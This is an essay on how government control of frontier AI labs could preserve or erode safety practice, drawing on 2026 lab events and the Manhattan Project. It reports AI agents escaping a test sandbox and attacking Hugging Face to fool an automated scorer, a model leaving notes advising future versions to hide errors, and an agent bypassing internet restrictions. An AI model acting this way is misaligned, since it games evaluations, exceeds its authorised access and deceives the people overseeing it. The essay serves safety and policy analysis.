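# Keeping safety expertise and practice intact when frontier AI moves into government hands

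## Forms of government control over a frontier AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Each of these companies has a safety practice, made up of the people it employs to find and limit the dangers of what it builds, and their tests, rules and working habits. The models have become useful for cyber operations, intelligence and military planning, and the US government increasingly wants influence over who sees them, who uses them and when they go on sale. If that influence grows enough, a lab's safety practice may have to continue inside secret government work, and it is unclear how much of it would survive.

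Suppose a lab's safety researchers arrive on Monday and learn that the government has classified their project. A paper due out that week stays unpublished. Two colleagues who are not US citizens can no longer open the shared files, and outside testers have lost access to the model. The researchers who remain have the same model and the same tests, but they don't know whom to tell if a test goes badly, or whether that person could halt the training run.

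A government takeover of a frontier AI lab could harm safety or might even improve it, depending largely on the kind of control the government takes. "Nationalization" is too broad a term for these arrangements. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* distinguishes custody of the models, authority over release, control of access and final decision rights, with seizure of the company as the most extreme form.

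### From customer to owner

In the mildest form of control, the government is a customer. It buys access to a model, while the lab employs the safety staff and decides what to release. A large customer can still press the lab to change the contract terms. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in early 2026 the Pentagon wanted those restrictions removed. The dispute was over how the military could use Claude, not over Anthropic's control of its own releases.

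A government can involve itself more closely in a model's release by testing the model, while leaving the release decision to the lab. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer early access for up to 30 days before a broader release. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* notes. The lab therefore keeps its safety staff and the release decision, while government testers also assess its model against a classified benchmark.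 Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so it is unclear how much a lab's own researchers will learn about why their model was designated as covered.

When the government holds a veto, the lab still employs the safety staff but no longer makes the final decision. The United States has no settled form of this arrangement, but something similar happened in 2026, when the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because of a reported way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision among themselves, and it remains unclear who had the authority to make it. Amazon Web Services reportedly raised the alarm, so a lab's computing supplier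 may also influence release decisions.

The legal basis for a compulsory veto is hard to identify. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, shortlisted three statutes on which a president might base mandatory vetting and quickly dismissed two, leaving the Defense Production Act. A state could also act before the federal government. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported in November that California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent lab monitors.

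Governments directed the work of laboratories long before AI. In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the facility and sets the mission, and a university or company runs it. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, is the standard example. The contractor employs the safety staff, but the government decides what may leave the site. No US frontier lab operates this way, but the Trump administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its 2027 defence budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. A company could in principle train or run models on that infrastructure under government orders.

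Government ownership can range from a small stake to the whole company, and a small stake gives less control than a veto. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, places small non-voting stakes at the mild end of this range and notes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent. A non-voting shareholder does not hire the safety staff or choose the launch date, but a government with full ownership would do both, directly or through a state company. The legal basis is uncertain even for small stakes. According to Lawfare, Senator Jack Reed implied that the Defense Department had relied on the Defense Production Act for its equity stakes in companies, and he noted that the Act does not mention equity.

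According to the Cairo Review, government control is likely to escalate in stages. The government would first demand visibility through reports, evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters, then require its permission for some deployments, then move selected development into classified streams and secure facilities. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if these measures fell short or a crisis hit, because it would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. The process could speed up if a model showed alarming cyber or biological abilities, officials learned of a big training run too late, the military came to depend on the models, or China made a breakthrough.

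In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier lab, gives the legal obstacles much less weight, arguing that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law. Both views seem right over different periods, since present law is a useful guide to the next year or two of ordinary politics but much less so to the month after a disaster. A lab can also lose much of its freedom without changing owners. The Cairo Review is among the sources that say this partial nationalization, meaning state power over a lab's decisions without ownership, has already begun.

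### Classification, clearances and compartments

Classification is an official decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security. US officials mark such information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how severe the damage would be. A person who passes it on without authorization can go to prison.

Under rules that President Obama set in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which is secret by statute from the moment anyone thinks of it. Officials would therefore normally need a contract with a private lab before they could classify its research. The more the lab worked under government direction, rather than selling a finished product, the more of its safety research would count as work for the government. The same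 rules forbid officials to classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders who cannot see a document will struggle to tell when officials have broken them.

A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information. The government grants it after a background investigation, can withdraw it, and as a rule gives it only to citizens. When safety work requires a clearance, the lab still decides whom it employs, but the government now decides which of those employees can do the work.

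Compartmentalization restricts even people with security clearances to the information their own task requires. This limits the harm that one spy or careless employee can do, but it also hinders safety work, much of which consists of noticing that two odd results are related. Under strict compartmentalization, a researcher who finds a model behaving deceptively in one test may never learn that another team saw the same thing a month earlier.

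The strongest argument for secrecy applies to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. That argument doesn't automatically extend to testing methods or results. A lab could keep its weights secret and still publish most of what its safety team learns, unless the people who decide what to classify find it simpler to classify everything.

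### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. It has since renewed the act at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Three of the act's titles remain in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I covers orders to companies, and Title III covers funding, such as loans and purchase commitments. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including the power to gather information. President Biden used Title VII to require AI developers to report on training and safety tests, in an order that has since been rescinded.

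Title I gives the Defense Production Act its coercive power. It is routinely used to put the government's orders ahead of everyone else's. For an AI lab, that would mean giving the government priority access to the same product that other customers get. But the President can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions that he sets. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic give up its restrictions on Claude. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described this as one of several unprecedented steps the Pentagon was considering.

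Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether the Pentagon could have used the Act against Anthropic depends on what exactly it demanded. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, it could say that it was buying the same product on different terms, and the broad wording of the Act's allocation power helps that argument. Anthropic could answer that it sells no such product to anyone. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

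Forcing a company to retrain a model to remove its built-in safeguards would look much more like ordering a new product. It would also raise a free-speech question, since no court has settled whether a company's choices in training a model are a form of expression. Courts have had little chance to define the limits of the allocation power because governments have barely used it since the Korean War. That may not help a company much, since, as Rozenshtein notes, the threat of using the power only has to be credible enough to change behaviour.

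To use Title I of the Defense Production Act, the President must also find, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without significantly dislocating the civilian market. This condition fits AI awkwardly, because a trained model can serve another customer for the price of the computing time, so chips are more plausibly scarce than Claude is. A House bill, which left committee in April 2026 on a 41-0 vote, would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Since presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely, the bill might add only modest protection for a lab.

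The Act also needs periodic renewal. It lapsed in October and November 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the stopgap funding law, would have moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The final text presumably included the extension, because he invoked the Act on 22 October to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

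An order under Title I of the Act does not classify any information or change who employs the safety staff. Congress long ago let the Act's original powers over wages and labour disputes expire, so the Act gives the government no obvious way to stop a researcher from quitting to avoid working on the order.

### What a lab could lose

A change of control need not spare or ruin safety practice as a whole, because its parts can fail separately.

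A government that takes control of a frontier lab can lose the lab's expertise, because researchers can resign. jhallard describes frontier labs as fickle and temperamental organizations, nothing like the steel foundries for which Congress wrote the Defense Production Act. The Cairo Review raises a similar concern about China, where a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. Keeping all the staff would preserve expertise but not necessarily the openness of research. The same people could run the same tests on the same model in a secure building without any other lab learning from the results.

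A lab can also keep up a safety practice after losing the expertise behind it. Labs publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A lab whose best testers have left can still issue a system card in the usual format with every release, but base it on weaker tests.

External scrutiny means examination by people the developer neither employs nor commands. It can continue after openness ends, for instance when a panel of outsiders with security clearances reads everything and publishes nothing. It can also end while a lab still publishes its results in full, if the lab lets nobody else run the model.

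Risk culture, meaning how people in an organization treat warnings, doubts and schedule pressure regardless of the written rules, is the hardest of these to observe. It can deteriorate even if the team, the papers and the outside reviewers all stay in place. For example, a senior official might set a deadline for the model, and two engineers who raise doubts might then be moved to other projects. Their colleagues would conclude that speaking up is risky and keep their own doubts private.

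The same four questions therefore apply to every case, from the Manhattan Project to the AI labs of 2026: who held the safety expertise, what they could publish, who outside could check the work, and who could stop it. The last question is an imperfect proxy for risk culture. Archives rarely show whether people habitually listened to warnings, but they tend to include orders to halt, and sometimes the name of a person who asked for one unsuccessfully.

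Opinions are divided on whether government control would weaken or strengthen safety practice. One view is that secrecy and a chain of command would erode it. Researchers who cannot publish lose their peers' criticism, those without clearances leave, and those who stay work under superiors who can suppress a warning and the evidence for it. The other view is that the main threat to safety is commercial. A lab that must release before its rivals will cut its testing short, and a government could remove that pressure, impose engineering discipline and guard the weights far better than a company can. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. In the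 wider political debate, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) objects to oligarchs controlling a weapon like AI, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite position on nationalization.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a government would be in less of a hurry than a company competing for customers. A government may be racing another government, with a deadline that is hidden from journalists and that safety engineers cannot question. If so, state control would replace commercial pressure on the schedule with pressure from that race. It might still protect the weights better, so both expectations could be right about different parts of the same lab.

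## Safety practice at private frontier labs in 2026

At the end of 2026, the companies hold most of the safety practice that a government takeover would put at risk. They employ the safety researchers, write the rules for testing models and choose which outsiders get access. Much of this is voluntary and the companies have changed it often, so a government programme should be compared with their actual practice rather than with an ideal lab.

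### Safety teams and their rules

Safety staff at a frontier lab test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse and study alignment, the problem of getting a model to do what its developers intend. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety staff. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which had been given four years to work out how to keep smarter-than-human AI systems in line with human values. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, resigned and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team later that year.

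OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, lost two heads between July 2024 and April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI then spread the team's work across several groups and gave oversight to a committee whose leadership rotates every year. In February 2026 the company reportedly closed its Mission Alignment team as well. Joshua Achiam, who had led teams working on safety and mission alignment, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, both left in July, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026).

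After Heidecke's departure, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended this as giving safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He has a point, since a separate safety team may hear about a model too late to change it. But with one executive responsible for both, a researcher with a worrying result probably has fewer senior people to tell who aren't also responsible for research progress.

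The labs also have safety frameworks, which are written rules about which abilities they test models for and what they must do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

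Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and has since loosened it. The original policy promised that Anthropic would define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under third-level protections without having published those warning signs, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one defines capability thresholds for the fourth level.

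A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is fairly direct evidence that commercial competition weakens safety commitments.

Safety teams and frameworks could in principle continue in secret, but outsiders would no longer be able to see when someone relaxed the rules. Outsiders could trace Anthropic's changes because the company published successive versions of its policy.

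### Published research and outside tests

Published alignment research depends on openness more than the internal teams do. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has published several studies with OpenAI. In one they stress-tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and in another they showed that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. OpenAI has also disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Other labs can now search their own training records for similar notes, which they would not know to do if the finding were classified.

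The public can learn about some of the outside testing from system cards. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government AI institutes had tested its o3 model, and that it reports such findings in system cards where possible. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, though a state body, works with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement.

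Once a model is on sale, outsiders can look for weaknesses in it as customers, without a separate agreement on access, although they won't see its training data or internal reasoning. A government that kept its best models off the market would end this kind of scrutiny.

Publication also lets outsiders dispute a lab's conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's argument relied on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey was too small and too coarsely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. By then, METR's reviewers knew something about the models behind the reports, because earlier in the year Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment of AI agents inside the companies.

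The tests are not very mature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). This makes secrecy more harmful, because researchers are still learning which tests work, and criticism from other groups is one of the main ways they find out that a test doesn't.

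### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how slowly OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

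Hugging Face published the first technical account on 29 July, with code and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. On the same day, outside investigators Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, published a separate 91-page analysis.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, are unusually frank about the terms of their access. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. They could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis.

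OpenAI initially planned to host the investigators for two days, then invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, for a total of six days on its premises. They started with about 285 agent transcripts OpenAI had selected and ended with about 1,300, including the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a cache the agents had used as a message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The extra visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly, so it would have been much weaker after only the original two days.

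The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, although press accounts had commonly described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the main motive.

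The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents or search its training data, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. The three investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident that they would have. After the incident, METR called for independent investigators to be able to run every model involved and search its training data, according to The Decoder.

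OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could state whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. They identified one that did, about how the main model was trained and used. A classified programme might withhold both the evidence and any statement about whether its absence mattered. It would have more trouble suppressing an account like Hugging Face's, because a private victim does not normally collect logs on its own servers for the government.

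### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team has six people and gets company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

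Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Those in its lowest tier of access, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they evaluate, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

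METR's first big report on Anthropic after the announcement shows that an evaluator can learn much that it cannot publish. Over 11 weeks, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

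OpenAI moved later and offered less. It had already tried a similar arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for flaws in its system for monitoring agents. The researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified its claim that it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

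On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will spend about six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The agreements are in place, but Apollo did not say when its work would begin.

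OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak with, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say when a refusal has limited its conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of the September promise. He points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

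That criticism seems right about OpenAI. But the arrangements at both companies already look somewhat like secret government work, with controlled devices and an employer who decides what the public may read. A government could keep such evaluators by giving them clearances, but it would have to deliberately preserve METR's right to publish its conclusions and to tell readers when evidence is missing.

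### Researchers who speak or leave

Safety researchers at private labs have often resigned in protest, and many have continued the same work elsewhere. Leike went on to co-lead an alignment team at Anthropic. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, partly because she thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In February 2026, OpenAI's Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in the New York Times, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a resignation letter, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

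The lab loses expertise when these employees leave, but the wider field can keep it. Departing employees also give the public information that managers did not choose to release. Even at a private company, employees are not completely free to leave and speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI had clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

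Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him, without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

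OpenAI responded that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also refers to an unspecified breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, which weakens any arrangement that relies on candid conversations. The three researchers could at least give their account publicly within days.

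### Pauses in training

The labs also stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer.

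These pauses count against the claim that a company under commercial pressure will never stop. They are weaker evidence of a healthy risk culture, since OpenAI's pauses followed failures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The companies still hold the power to stop work. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business kept control over safety and security decisions when the company restructured. The group argues that the nonprofit must answer for how it handled the July incident. Outside evaluators can publish a warning, but managers decided on each of these pauses, and because the pauses are voluntary, the companies can also decide when to resume.

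## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946: secrecy and safety in one organisation

In 1940, most American nuclear physicists worked at universities and decided for themselves what to publish. Some began keeping secrets before any official asked them to. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he pressed his colleague Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer. Szilard's secrecy may therefore have slowed the German programme, though that programme also lacked money and urgency.

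The US government first paid for bomb research through a civilian agency's contracts with universities. It moved the work to the Army in 1942, and *The atomic bomb* (2026) dates the formal start of the Manhattan Project to August of that year. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, took command in September.

### Scientists under Army command

The scientists who designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, remained civilians. The University of California employed them under an Army contract, which made Los Alamos an early example of a contractor-operated laboratory. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official record of Los Alamos, describes a fenced laboratory inside a fenced army post. The post's commanding officer and the scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, each reported to Groves.

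Groves planned to turn the laboratory into a military one once the dangerous work of assembling bombs began, and to let its scientists become officers. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and Bacher accepted his job on the condition that he would resign the day the laboratory became military. The Army later dropped the plan because, according to Hawkins and colleagues, the difficulties it had expected with civilian staff never appeared.

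Groves could also overrule his own security officers, who refused to clear Oppenheimer because of his past associations. In a passage from his memoirs, reposted as *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, Groves recalls deciding that Oppenheimer's value outweighed the risk. He ordered the clearance on 20 July 1943, after Oppenheimer had been running the laboratory for months. Oppenheimer kept his clearance until 1954.

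### Compartmentalization and the colloquium

Groves wanted each person to know everything needed for their own job and nothing more. This was a natural rule for someone in his position. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) points out that Groves thought the scientists' work was crucial but only one of the project's many parts. Tens of thousands of people were building and running factories, and most could do so without knowing what the factories were for. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves also wanted scientists to spend all their time on the bomb and avoid research with no immediate use.

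The rule was especially strict between sites. An agreement of June 1943 allowed a few named scientists from Los Alamos to exchange information with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Fermi had built the first reactor. They could discuss chemistry, metallurgy and certain nuclear properties. They could not discuss the design of the bomb or of the plutonium production reactors, or compare schedules for the bulk supply of uranium and plutonium.

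Los Alamos therefore received vague and contradictory estimates of when its material would arrive. Its Governing Board, made up of Oppenheimer and his senior staff, complained that this made scheduling impossible. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until November 1943.

Many of the scientists had met compartmentalization in earlier war work, and they vigorously opposed it inside Los Alamos. Physicists, chemists and engineers would have to solve unpredictable problems together, so nobody could list in advance what each person needed to know. Hawkins and colleagues describe a compromise in which staff could talk freely inside the laboratory and in return accepted a remote site and unusually severe restrictions on contact with everyone else. Groves made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy, so Army officers would not control what the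 scientists told each other.

The most visible result was a weekly colloquium. Anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend, which excluded most technicians and clerks. A regular visitor would learn nearly everything about the laboratory's problems and progress. Hawkins and colleagues admit that the colloquium was hard to justify on narrow technical grounds and seemed the greatest hazard to military security. They thought it was mainly valuable for maintaining a sense of common effort and responsibility. Speakers sometimes left out quantities to make the information less useful to an enemy.

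This openness probably helped when the original plan failed. In April 1944 a group under the physicist Emilio Segrè found that plutonium from reactors contained a large share of an unwanted isotope, as *The atomic bomb* recounts. Los Alamos had to abandon its design for a plutonium gun, in which one piece of plutonium is fired into another, and switch to implosion, in which explosives compress the metal. The staff already knew about implosion because the introductory lectures of April 1943 had outlined both methods.

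The officers' worries about security were also reasonable. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. He worked on implosion himself and would have learned much of the design even if the laboratory had been compartmentalized, but free discussion can only have made learning it easier.

The laboratory had some external scrutiny, but only from people with clearances. A committee that Groves appointed reviewed the programme in the spring of 1943, approved Oppenheimer's security policy and called for a large expansion of the engineering work. The committee was only partly independent, because one of its five members had attended Oppenheimer's planning conference the summer before. Niels Bohr was a more useful critic. When he arrived as a consultant that December, he found that production pressure had led the physicists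 to neglect the fission process, which made some of their predictions unreliable. He prompted new experiments that settled many of the open questions.

### The storage hazard at Oak Ridge

The best-known account of compartmentalization endangering workers comes from Richard Feynman, who led a small theoretical group at Los Alamos in his mid-twenties. *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave some thirty years later, describes how the episode began when staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring the amount of uranium-235, the explosive isotope, in their samples, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. Segrè said he would have to go and watch them. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep all the information about Los Alamos in one place.

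When Segrè finally got in, he saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. They told him they would handle the purified material the same way. He asked whether it might explode, a danger they had never heard of. According to Feynman, the Army's first reaction was that Segrè's visit had been a mistake because it had upset the workers.

The Army had considered the risk. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed (about 20 kilograms, in Feynman's telling) and that the plant would never have that much in one place. But that figure was for metal. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so a chain reaction can start in a solution with a small fraction of that amount. People at Los Alamos knew this, but the people designing the storage rooms at Oak Ridge did not.

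Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where material would accumulate. Robert Christy's group at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely be kept in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman went to the plant instead. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but missed another stack on the other side of the same wall, close enough for neutrons to pass between them. The plant could remedy the problems simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes further apart.

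But a colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff only the rules, without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman objected that people could not reliably follow such rules without understanding them. Oppenheimer had foreseen a dispute and told him to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety if the right technical people did not come to the meeting. Feynman now used the same words to demand that the staff be fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

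The engineers at Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant. Feynman returned a few months later to check the blueprints, which he could barely read. He pointed at a symbol to find out whether it was a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and saw that he had found a flaw in a design that was supposed to survive the failure of any one valve.

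Feynman was a gifted storyteller, and the dialogue and the colonel's five minutes depend on his own account. *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, on the tourism site Explore Oak Ridge, places the episode at the Y-12 plant in 1944 but adds little independent evidence. The official history by Hawkins and colleagues supports the setting. It reports that isolating Los Alamos from the other sites was a basic Army policy, that the laboratory needed to know how Oak Ridge analysed its uranium, and that it obtained this kind of contact only after "the most earnest representations".

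The physics in Feynman's account is also sound. In May 1944 a small reactor at Los Alamos started a chain reaction with less than 600 grams of uranium-235 dissolved in water. Feynman exaggerates when he says that the plant would have blown up, because an accident of this kind usually produces a burst of radiation and heat that can kill people nearby but leaves the building standing. Such an accident happened at Y-12 in 1958, when enriched uranium solution ran into a drum and the resulting chain reaction irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived.

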